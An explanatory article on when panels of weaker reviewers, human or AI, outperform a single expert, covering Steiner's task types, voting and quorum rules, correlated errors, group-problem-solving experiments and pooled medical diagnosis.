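# Which evaluation tasks gain from dividing the work among weaker reviewers

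## How the type of task limits what a group can add

Anyone who has to judge a long mathematical proof, a large code change or a plan for a risky project can send it to one expert, or to several weaker reviewers and combine their reports. Journals, hospitals and software firms have made this choice for decades. People who oversee AI systems now make it too, because those systems produce more code, proofs and reports than experts have time to read, and because AI models can do some of the reviewing. Here, a reviewer is any person or AI model that judges a piece of work, and a weaker reviewer is one that is less accurate alone than the available expert.

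Extra reviewers help a great deal on some tasks, hardly at all on others, and do harm on a few. Explanations of the difference usually start with the work of Ivan Steiner, a social psychologist who studied small groups. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), Steiner objected that researchers had often confused what groups accomplish with what they can accomplish. Steiner developed the account in a 1972 book, *Group Process and Productivity*.

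### Potential and process loss

Jorgensen (1973), in *Group size*, a dissertation with Steiner on its committee, lays out the parts of the model. Task demands are whatever the task requires of those who do it: the knowledge and skills, and the way these have to fit together. Resources are what the members of a particular group know and can do. Demands and resources together fix the group's potential productivity, the best result it could reach if it used everybody perfectly. Process is what the members then actually do, and in Steiner's equation it can only subtract:

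actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Later psychologists added a term for process gains, since being in a group sometimes makes people work harder or think better. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, include this term. They also show why a group's potential needs its own measurement, using a hypothetical example in which one person pulls a weight of 100 kg and four people together pull 105 kg. The group outperforms the individual but pulls far less than four people should be able to.

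Researchers compare interacting groups with nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their results combined afterwards. In brainstorming experiments, interacting groups rarely produced as many ideas as nominal groups of the same size, mainly because only one person can talk at a time.

A group can also fail to adopt the right answer when one of its members already has it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment by Torrance with three-person US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot, who ranked highest, had solved the problem before the discussion, one crew in ten failed to adopt the solution, compared with a third of crews when the gunner had solved it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports a similar loss among AI models. On Lost at Sea, a survival exercise from organisational psychology, teams did substantially worse than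 their one expert member, even when the others were told in their prompts who the expert was and urged to defer.

It is less clear how fast these losses grow with group size. Jorgensen had students answer eight multiple-choice questions, first alone and then in units of one, two, three, five or seven. Scores rose with size, as the model predicts, but process loss stayed fairly constant, although Jorgensen had expected it to increase. The largest groups had only seven members, so the experiment is a poor guide to a panel of twenty.

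Reviewers who never talk to each other don't have to wait their turn to speak and don't defer to higher-ranking members. If they still do worse as a group than they could, the cause is the rule used to combine their separate reports into one verdict, and the right rule depends on the task.

### Four ways to combine contributions

On an additive task, the group's result is the sum of its members' contributions. The standard example is pulling a weight. In reviewing, the nearest case is several people each listing the defects in a long document and an editor merging the lists. A defect that two reviewers both report counts only once. If the members are equally strong and their findings don't overlap, the group's potential result grows in proportion to its size.

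A disjunctive task needs only one member to succeed, provided the group recognises the success and adopts it. Solving a mathematical puzzle and finding one fatal error in a proof are both disjunctive tasks. The best member's ability limits how well the group can do. A larger group is more likely to contain someone able enough, though each added member helps less than the one before. Whether the group recognises a right answer depends on demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the answer can show the others that it is right.

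Conjunctive tasks require every member to succeed, so the weakest contribution sets the result. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of roped climbers, who move at the pace of the slowest member. Approving an aircraft design is a conjunctive reviewing task when each engineer is solely responsible for one system and a mistake in any system is enough to bring the aircraft down. A group's potential on these tasks falls as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody very weak.

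On a compensatory task, the group averages its members' judgments, and errors in opposite directions cancel. In the classic case, which Francis Galton reported in 1907, visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, but the median was within 0.8% of the true weight. Reviewers are doing a compensatory task if they each score an essay, or each estimate the chance that a plan will fail, and someone then takes the mean. Steiner also recognised discretionary tasks, on which the group decides how much weight each member gets.

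Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, define the types as operations on the members' contributions: sum, maximum, minimum and average. They add that the type lies in how the contributions are combined, not in the task material itself. A committee can therefore apply the wrong rule. The University of Oregon's teaching notes, *Group Problem Solving*, list this as a typical problem for groups, and one of their examples is treating a disjunctive task as compensatory. This mistake is easy to make in reviewing. Suppose four reviewers score a proof out of ten, and the one who has found a fatal gap gives it 1 while the others give it 9. The mean is 7, so the proof passes despite the gap.

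### Pooling and division

Steiner also distinguished unitary tasks, on which everyone must do the same thing, from divisible ones, on which members can take different subtasks. A committee can therefore review a work in two ways. In pooling, each reviewer judges the whole work and someone combines the verdicts. In division, each reviewer checks a different part of the work or looks for a different kind of flaw. For example, one reviewer might check a paper's statistics while another checks its chemistry.

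Dividing a conjunctive task can keep the weakest member from limiting the group's performance. In Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's climbing example, the strongest climbers can go ahead on the hard passages and fix ropes to help the rest, so the party does better than its slowest member would alone.

In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) gave a formal argument that supports the same conclusion. They reanalysed an experiment by Shaw in which people tried to solve river-crossing puzzles, either alone or in groups of four. On one puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals and 3 of 5 groups succeeded. If a group succeeds only when it contains someone who can solve the whole puzzle, the individual results predict that 46% of groups would succeed, somewhat below the 60% observed.

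Lorge and Solomon then supposed that the puzzle has two stages. Say 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. A group of four succeeds if it contains someone who can do both stages, or one person for each stage, so the predicted success rate is 61%. About 13 points of that come from groups in which nobody could have solved the puzzle alone.

This is weak evidence about Shaw's groups, because there were five of them and Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit the result. Logically, though, a committee can still complete a task that none of its members could complete alone, if the task has separable parts that call for different abilities. Pooling verdicts on the whole task can't achieve this, however many are pooled, when each person fails at some part.

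### Detection and false alarms

Take a flaw that a weak reviewer notices with probability 0.3 and an expert with probability 0.7. These probabilities are detection rates, the share of real flaws that a reviewer reports. Four weak reviewers read the whole work independently, and the committee follows an any-objection rule: it rejects the work if at least one of them reports a flaw. All four miss the flaw with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.24. The committee therefore catches it with probability

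1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76,

which is better than the expert. Three weak reviewers would have reached only 0.66, and a fifth would add about 7 points more. In general, *n* independent reviewers with detection rate *p* catch a flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Lorge and Solomon used this formula for groups whose members cooperate without helping or hindering one another. According to *Enhancing Team Performance* (National Academies Press), newly formed groups that talk freely do not exceed the figure it gives and generally fall well below it. This is a reason to collect reviewers' objections separately before anyone discusses them.

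The any-objection rule also raises the false-alarm rate. If each weak reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 0.05, objecting to one sound piece of work in twenty, then four independent reviewers all pass a sound piece with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The committee's false-alarm rate is therefore about 0.19.

Suppose the expert also has a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and that 20 pieces of work in a batch of 100 are flawed. The expert catches 14 of the flawed pieces and wrongly rejects 4 sound ones. The committee catches about 15 flawed pieces, one more than the expert, but wrongly rejects about 15 sound ones, eleven more than the expert. That may be an excellent trade if somebody can check each objection in a minute and a missed flaw is a disaster, but it is a bad one if every objection sends the work back for a month.

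Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares organisations where two reviewers must both approve a project with those where either can approve it alone. If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the project passes with probability *p*² under the first rule and *p*(2 − *p*) under the second. Requiring both approvals rejects more good projects, while requiring only one accepts more bad ones. The weak reviewers above each pass flawed work 70% of the time, so a pair lets through 49% of it if both must approve and 91% if either can.

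Dividing the work changes both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If the four reviewers each read a different quarter of the work, only one of them reads the flaw. That reviewer must catch it with probability above 0.76 for division to beat pooling on detection, so reading a smaller part would have to raise a weak reviewer's detection rate to more than two and a half times its original 0.3. However, a reviewer who reads only a quarter of the text is less likely to raise a false alarm. If false alarms arise evenly along the text, the committee's overall rate falls from 0.19 back to 0.05. Division also leaves no reviewer able to catch a flaw that shows only when someone reads two of the quarters together.

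### Majorities and Condorcet's theorem

Many committees vote instead. Let three of the same weak reviewers judge the work and let the majority decide. At least two must notice the flaw, which happens with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.22.

Under majority voting, the committee does worse than any one of its members, who would have caught the flaw 30% of the time. Adding members lowers the rate further, and a majority of eleven catches the flaw 8% of the time. The reviewers are as able as before, but the voting rule discards a lone correct objection, which is what matters on a disjunctive task.

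The mathematics behind this goes back to a theorem on majority decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability *p* above one half of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

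Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why. They can change the outcome only when the existing votes split by a margin of one and both newcomers vote for the losing side. They are *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. Each new pair is therefore more likely to help than to hurt if *p* is above one half, and more likely to hurt if *p* is below it. In the second case, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as more pairs join.

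The requirement that all voters be equally good matters when weaker reviewers are added to an expert. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two assistants are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time. Although each assistant does better than a coin toss, together they outvote the expert too often for the vote to be as accurate as the expert alone.

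In practice, voting also fails to use much of a group's ability. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested thirteen small and mid-sized open AI models in teams of up to thirty copies of the same model. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time on average, and at least one of thirty copies was right 54% of the time. Choosing the most common answer captured almost none of that increase, because voting converges on the answer a model gives most often, which is wrong on many problems. The prompts asked for the answer before any reasoning, which kept the scores low, but the gap between what the group could get right and what voting got right does not depend on high scores.

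Reviewers who catch fewer than half of all flaws can sometimes still benefit from pooling their judgments. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, point out that Condorcet's theorem describes a voter by a single accuracy, whereas anyone looking for a danger can err in two ways, by missing it or by imagining it. The weak reviewers above are right on 30% of flawed work and 95% of sound work. If half of all work is flawed, their overall accuracy is 62.5%, but a large group of them voting by majority would pass everything and be right only half the time. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the overall accuracy alone would wrongly predict that the group is almost always right.

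Marshall and colleagues' remedy is to set a quorum, a required number of objections, whose share of the group lies between the reviewers' false-alarm rate and their detection rate. For the weak reviewers, that means between 5% and 30% of the committee. If the group is large enough and its reviewers are independent, flawed work will then nearly always reach the quorum and sound work rarely will. A simple majority meets this condition only if reviewers catch more than half of real flaws and wrongly flag less than half of sound work.

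The same formulas give the following results for different committees, all with independent reviewers:

| Reviewers | Objections needed to reject | Flawed work caught | Sound work wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak reviewer | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| One expert | 1 | 70% | 5% |
| Three weak reviewers | 2 | 22% | 0.7% |
| Four weak reviewers | 1 | 76% | 19% |
| Twenty weak reviewers | 1 | 99.9% | 64% |
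| Twenty weak reviewers | 4 | 89% | 1.6% |
| Twenty weak reviewers | 11 | 2% | under 0.1% |

Twenty weak reviewers beat the expert on both measures with a quorum of four, but are nearly useless under majority rule. The any-objection rule suits a small committee, where a single objector is a large share of the group (25% in a committee of four). A large committee using this rule also needs a way to filter out bad objections, such as checking each one on its merits.

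### Averages and shared errors

All these figures depend on reviewers being independent, which they rarely are. They have read the same textbooks or are looking at the same misleading evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, secret ballots do not solve this, because votes that don't influence one another can still be wrong together when they have a common cause.

The cost is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose each of *n* judges gives a score, that each score's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error variance of their average is

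(σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. With ρ = 0, the variance of the committee's average error is σ²/*n*, which shrinks as judges are added. With ρ = 1 it stays at σ², so the committee is no more accurate than one judge. In between, *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.3, that is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 3.3, so any number of further judges would add less than one independent opinion to the nine. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called upper bounds of this kind "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges and got about 2.2.

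If weak judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, even an infinite committee has an error variance of 0.3σ², which corresponds to a typical error about 55% as large as one judge's. An expert whose typical error is smaller than that is more accurate than any number of such judges. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that the judges share, such as a tendency to score too high. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that bias common to a model's repeated answers made up about 87% of its squared error on rough numerical estimates, so averaging removed only about 6% of the error.

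Shared errors also make the any-objection rule less effective. The weak reviewers' 30% detection rate could arise because each has a 60% chance of noticing any given flaw in one half of all flaws, while none of them can see the other half. Four such reviewers would together catch 97% of the visible half and nothing else, or 49% of all flaws, compared with 76% for four reviewers whose errors are independent. Even a hundred would catch no more than 50%, well short of the expert's 70%. A single reviewer's detection rate isn't enough to tell whether reviewers share blind spots. That requires comparing what different reviewers miss on the same items.

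### How one job changes type

The type of task depends on how the reviewers' results are combined, so the same reviewers reading the same document can face different types of task. Suppose a program has three serious flaws, one in each of three modules, and each module has its own reviewer, who independently catches the flaw with probability 0.7. If the question is whether to reject the program, one discovery is enough. The task is disjunctive, and the reviewers succeed with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. If the team must repair every flaw before shipping the program, all three reviewers have to succeed. The task is then conjunctive, and the probability of success is 0.7³, or 34%.

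A second reader for each module helps a good deal with the repair. Each module then has a 91% chance that at least one of its readers finds the flaw, and the group finds all three flaws 75% of the time. With three readers per module, it finds all three 92% of the time. This calculation uses Lorge and Solomon's formula for problems in stages, with modules in place of stages. It works out the chance that at least one reader succeeds on each module, then multiplies those chances together. By the same formula, an extra reviewer on the conjunctive version of the job usually helps most on the module with the weakest coverage.

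Certification, a statement that no part of the work has a flaw, is conjunctive in the same way. It is true only if every part is sound, so misjudging any one part can make it false. If ten reviewers each judge one part and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Under the any-objection rule, every reviewer must consent for work to be accepted, which is why the committee of four that caught flaws so well passes only 81% of sound work.

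An objection and a clean verdict therefore carry different weight. Someone can often check an objection directly by looking at the line the reviewer points to. A clean verdict gives them nothing specific to check, so its value depends entirely on how likely the reviewers were to object if there was a flaw. Suppose one piece of work in five is flawed. If four independent weak reviewers all raise no objection, the chance of a flaw drops from 20% to about 7%, roughly the same as after a clean verdict from the expert. If the four share the blind spot described above, the chance drops only to 14%.

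## Laboratory tasks on which groups beat their best member

People who work on a problem together can correct each other's mistakes, which separate reviewers cannot do. But discussion takes time, and people sometimes persuade each other of a wrong answer. Psychologists have compared these gains and losses for decades with conflicting results, partly because most experiments used a single task. Researchers who studied brainstorming mostly concluded that groups waste effort, while those who studied logic puzzles often concluded the opposite.

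### Twenty tasks under the same conditions

*The Task Space*, an article in *Management Science*, reports an experiment designed to settle such conflicts. The researchers collected 102 tasks from published studies of groups and wrote 24 questions about them, such as whether a task has a correct answer and whether members can usefully work on separate parts. Online workers answered 23 of these for every task, and their average answer, between 0 and 1, became the task's score on that feature. The researchers answered the remaining question themselves.

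They then chose 20 varied tasks, including anagrams, typing, moral dilemmas, advertisement writing and the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. They created three versions of each, at different levels of complexity, and assigned 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six.

For comparison, the researchers formed nominal groups, as large as the real ones, from randomly chosen people who had worked alone on the same version of the task. They said a real group had a weak advantage if it did better than a random member of the nominal group, and a strong advantage if it did better than the nominal group's best member.

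Groups beat their average member in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size, and their best member in 26%. Counted by task, they beat the average member on 19 of the 20 tasks and the best member on only five. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

Someone who has no idea which of several similar people is best at a task should therefore nearly always give it to the group. If they know who is best, they should usually choose that person instead, except on the minority of tasks where groups beat their best member.

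### Features that predicted an advantage

Traditional task types were little help in identifying the tasks on which groups beat their best member. The researchers tested the eight categories that the psychologist Joseph McGrath proposed in 1984, which separate generating ideas, for example, from solving problems with correct answers. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict group advantage on the other five. With McGrath's categories alone, the model did no better than assuming every task would show the average advantage. With all 24 features, its typical error in predicting strong advantage fell from 0.37 to 0.28, where 1 equals the best individual's score.

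To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the scores for one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Demonstrable correctness mattered most. Shuffling its scores raised the model's error by about 20% for strong advantage and 15% for weak advantage. Creativity came second, at just over 10% for both, and divisibility was third for strong advantage, at about 5%. Groups had a greater advantage on tasks that scored higher on these three features, and a smaller one when it was less certain whether a solution would work.

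Word Construction and Advertisement Writing show how these features combine. In the first, people make as many words as they can from a set of letters, and in the second they write an advertisement. Both call for creative thinking, but groups had a strong advantage only in Word Construction. Anyone can tell whether a string of letters is an English word, so each member can add words without much discussion. In Advertisement Writing, nobody can be sure which version will attract more customers, and the groups got caught up in arguing about it. Groups also did very well on anagrams, where a right answer is obvious once somebody proposes it, and very badly on moral dilemmas.

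The creativity result and the brainstorming experiments use different baselines, so they do not necessarily conflict. Brainstorming researchers count the different ideas in the merged lists of a nominal group, whose members work alone, whereas this experiment compared the group with one person. When asked for ways to categorise food, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Two people who each matched that individual could produce as many by merging separate lists, as long as no more than 40% of one list repeated the other. Merged lists are the relevant comparison for reviewers listing defects, so this experiment gives them no reason to hold a meeting.

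The ranking of features is less certain than the overall percentages. The researchers assigned people to tasks but did not vary one feature while holding the others fixed, and features tend to occur together. Twenty tasks are also few for separating the effects of 24 features. The evidence is strongest for demonstrable correctness, because a separate line of experiments going back to the 1970s supports it and explains how it works.

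### Demonstrability and "truth wins"

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer within some system such as mathematics or language, from judgmental tasks, which depend on taste, values or opinion. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two. In 1986 Laughlin and a colleague, Ellis, listed four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

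- The members share a system of ideas, such as the rules of arithmetic, within which they can settle the question.
- The problem contains enough information for a solution.
- Members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others why.

If all four conditions hold, one member with the right answer should be enough for the whole group to adopt it. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", and a group needs it to reach its potential on a disjunctive task.

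Two of the conditions concern the people in the group more than the problem. A gap in a proof may be plain to mathematicians in the field but impossible to demonstrate to a committee that doesn't know the definitions. Group members may also lack the motivation to find the right answer. Nate Meikle, a business researcher who has studied demonstrability in organisational teams, points out in Niccum (2022), *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, that an employee may want to please the boss more than to get the right answer.

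Laughlin's letters-to-numbers problem meets the conditions unusually well. The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, and the solvers try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters, say F. They then guess what a letter stands for, such as A = 1, and learn whether the guess is true.

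Some sums are much more informative than others. If the answer to A + B is A, then B must be 0. Adding all ten letters is even better. The digits from 0 to 9 sum to 45, so the first letter of the answer stands for 4 and the second for 5. A person who thinks of this can explain it to anyone who can add.

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) gave two such problems to individuals and to groups of two to five people. The British Psychological Society reports that 760 students took part. Groups of three, four and five solved the problems in fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. These three group sizes did not differ measurably. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups and, according to Scientific American, did only as well as two people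 working separately.

*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) reports the same pattern with 90 other students. Groups of three needed 6.7 trials on average, while the best of three individuals needed 8.5. Pairs needed 8.9, the same as the best of two individuals. Most individuals and about half of the pairs wasted a trial on an equation whose answer they could have worked out from an earlier one, but only two of the ten groups of three did. Wiley and Jensen think that a third person makes a group more likely to examine a disagreement on its merits. That is plausible, but ten groups are too few to establish it, and the difference in wasted trials could be due to chance.

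The groups of three did better than "truth wins" alone can explain, because a group that only adopted its best member's answers would match that member. To beat its best member, a group must have members who contribute different steps, as in Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model, or who catch each other's errors before the group uses up a trial.

Groups gain less when the right answer is harder to prove. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an earlier experiment by Laughlin and colleagues, groups of four tried to infer a general rule from examples. They found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but they avoided implausible rules as well as the best individual. This is probably because members could show that a proposed rule was wrong more easily than that it was right, since one counterexample refutes a rule, while examples that fit it may also fit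 other rules. This suggests that discussion will help reviewers more in testing a specific objection than in deciding that a long document has no flaws.

### Arguments and confidence

A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds most confident, which is a bad reason because a confident reviewer can be wrong. Researchers have studied this possibility with logic problems that most people get wrong.

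The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The correct choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Individuals solve the standard version 10% to 20% of the time, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014), but Moshman and Geil found in 1998 that 70% to 80% of people solved it after discussing it in small groups.

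This is more than expected if groups only adopted a solution that a member already had. With individual success rates of 10% to 20%, a group of five has a 41% to 67% chance of including someone who can solve the problem alone. Some groups probably worked out the answer during the discussion.

Trouche and colleagues ran their own experiment with a different puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

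Students first answered the puzzle alone, and 22% got it right with a valid explanation. They then discussed it in groups of three to five. After discussion, 14 of the 22 groups in the analysis had the right answer, including all 11 in which somebody had solved it beforehand. In five of those 11, one person persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer, and in four, the most confident member had started out wrong. The other three successful groups found the solution although none of their members had it at first. The analysis excluded one group in which a member had solved the puzzle but the group settled on another answer, arguing that "married" and "not married" might not cover every case, such as widowers.

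Written arguments also worked, though less well. In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues showed people one printed argument against their answer to the same puzzle, with no sign of how confident its author had been. Of the 166 people with the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one, and none of the 19 who had been right switched to the wrong one. When the researchers altered the puzzle to make the persuasive argument invalid, the argument misled only one person in 26. A committee that circulates written objections can therefore get some of the benefit of demonstrability without a meeting, but readers who can't ask questions are more likely to misunderstand them.

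Confidence played a larger role in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that when only one group member had the right answer, that person sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

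Trouche and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions may explain part of the conflict. A person who guesses correctly has no argument to offer, so Laughlin and Ellis's last condition is not met. The same would apply to a reviewer who gives a proof a low score because something feels wrong but cannot point to the faulty step. A committee can reduce both problems by asking each reviewer for written reasons before discussion starts.

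### When complexity helps a group

Logic puzzles are short, but much of reviewers' work is long and has parts that depend on each other. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) studied a task whose complexity they could increase without changing anything else. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and participants tried to get the highest total value while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbors". An easy version might have six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

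The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually. Then 196 groups of three and 234 individuals solved five new problems, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers identified the best member of a nominal group by first-round performance. This is closer to what a manager can do than Wiley and Jensen's method of picking the winner afterwards, because whoever does best on a particular problem wins partly by luck.

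Across all levels of complexity, groups scored slightly higher than a random individual, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly lower than the highest-scoring one, by about 0.08. On simple problems, groups were less efficient (score divided by time taken) than the best individuals. On the most complex problems, they were more efficient than the highest-scoring, the fastest and the most efficient individual.

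Records of every move show that groups always spent extra time exploring after they had found their best solution, and more time agreeing to submit it. This extra time was about the same for easy and hard problems, but the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew with complexity until it outweighed the extra time. Members could move different students at once, so division of labour is one possible reason groups saved time, although the experiment could not confirm it.

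"Efficiency" here refers to elapsed time, so three people working for six minutes count the same as one person doing so, although they use three times as much labour. A group may therefore be the right choice when a decision is urgent, but not when reviewers' time is scarce.

The groups failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution automatically so that the group can return to it, and giving one member the power to end the task. A review committee could similarly keep a list of every objection so that it doesn't forget a good one when the conversation moves on.

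Complexity helps groups on some tasks but not others. The experiment in *Management Science* again found that the weak advantage of groups on room assignment grew with complexity, but on Whac-a-Mole groups fell further behind as the game got harder. *The more the merrier?* reports that larger groups may perform worse on complex strategic problems whose solutions are hard to demonstrate, even when they are nominal groups, whose members never interact.

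### Combination rules and outside experts

The 24 features in *The Task Space* include some of Steiner's distinctions, such as whether a task is divisible, but not whether it is conjunctive, disjunctive or discretionary. The researchers regard those as strategies for solving a problem, and their features describe only a task's materials and goal. The experiment therefore can't show directly whether groups do better on disjunctive tasks than on conjunctive ones.

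It also doesn't show how a group beat its best member. A team solving anagrams might do so because one member persuaded the others, or because different members solved different anagrams and the team got credit for them all. Reviewers could get the second kind of gain by working separately and merging their results, but they would need to communicate in some way to get the first.

A larger problem in choosing between a committee and an expert is that the "best member" in these experiments came from the same pool as everyone else. If ability in the pool follows a bell curve, the best of three random people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, better than roughly four people in five. The best of six is about 1.27 above it, better than about nine in ten. A group that outperforms its best member has therefore beaten someone at about that level, who may not be an expert.

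None of these experiments compared the groups with a specialist, who can be far better than a group's best member. People with minimal training could do the laboratory tasks in a few minutes, and the participants were mostly students or online workers. Many people from such a pool would not know where to begin on a mathematical proof or a medical scan, and the best of six might still be far behind a professional.

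## Diagnosis and fact-checking: pooled non-experts against single experts

Several studies in medicine and fact-checking have compared groups of non-experts with single experts, and the groups usually did about as well or better. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the expert had the same time and information as the group, and on where the correct answers came from. In several of these studies, other experts supplied the correct answers, so a group that was right when those experts were wrong would have been scored as wrong.

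### Non-specialist doctors against specialists

The Human Diagnosis Project is an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. A user writes up a patient from their own practice, with symptoms, history and test results, and records the intended diagnosis. Other users work through the case alone and each submit a ranked list of possible diagnoses. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined the lists of two to nine users for 1,572 of these cases.

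A user's first diagnosis earned 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The three diagnoses with the most points became the group's answer. Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia and then embolism, another lists only embolism, and a third lists heart failure and then embolism. Embolism gets 2 points and the others get 1 each, so embolism ranks first even though only one doctor put it first. A group or an individual counted as correct if any of its top three diagnoses matched the case author's.

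Single users were right on 62.5% of cases, pairs on 75%, groups of five on 80% and groups of nine on 85.6%. Specialists attempted 166 cases in their own fields, such as cardiologists diagnosing heart cases, and were right on 66.3% of them. Groups with no such specialist were right on 77.7% with two members and 85.5% with nine.

However, the specialists scored only about two points higher than individual doctors from other fields, who scored 63.9%, and the difference could be chance. Senior doctors also did no better than doctors in training. The study mostly compares several people with one person of about the same ability, so it is poor evidence about tasks on which the expert is much better than the non-experts.

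Everyone saw the same case file, though a specialist in a clinic could also examine the patient or order another test. Barnett and colleagues don't report how long anyone spent. The correct answer was the case author's opinion, and one researcher decided whether each user's wording matched it. In trials of this scoring, two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.70. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.)

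The comparison favours groups, because a user could stop after one diagnosis while a group could fill its three places from several users' lists. But groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when the researchers counted only the first diagnosis from each user and each group.

Pooling works well here partly because there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose 30% of doctors name the right disease and the rest spread evenly over fourteen wrong ones, so that each wrong one gets 5%. In a large group, the right disease gets the most votes by a wide margin, even though most doctors missed it. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so the 30% who are right are outvoted. By the same reasoning, a committee learns more by asking reviewers to name the flaw than by asking them to vote pass or fail, since two people who independently point to the same line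 have probably found a real flaw.

### Why doctors of similar accuracy gain most

*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2020) compared experts and non-experts under the same conditions. The 1,245 participants sorted magnified photographs of skin lesions into seven categories, including melanoma and ordinary moles, with at most 25 seconds per image. Tissue tests had confirmed every malignant case, but some benign diagnoses were based on follow-up or expert consensus.

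Single non-experts were right 58.6% of the time and single experts 68.4%. The most common answer among eight non-experts was right 68.5% of the time, matching a single expert. The study counted anyone with up to ten years' experience of the technique as a non-expert, so the non-experts were not laypeople.

When judging only whether a lesion was malignant, the groups of eight caught slightly more cancers than single experts (76.9% against 74.0%), but they also wrongly flagged more benign lesions (19.9% against 14.2%).

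It is harder for a group of doctors to beat its best member. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues combined more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses made by more than 140 doctors. They used either the majority's answer or the most confident doctor's as the group's answer. Under both rules, groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best member did alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for spine images.

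The reason is that weaker colleagues can outvote the best doctor. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of three therefore helps only if two agreeing colleagues are more likely to be right than the best doctor. If each colleague is independently right with probability *b*, the majority beats a best doctor whose accuracy is below

*b*² / (*b*² + (1 − *b*)²).

If a doctor's colleagues are right 70% of the time, the doctor should decide alone only when right more than 84% of the time. This limit falls to 69% if the colleagues are right 60% of the time, so even a moderately better doctor should then decide alone.

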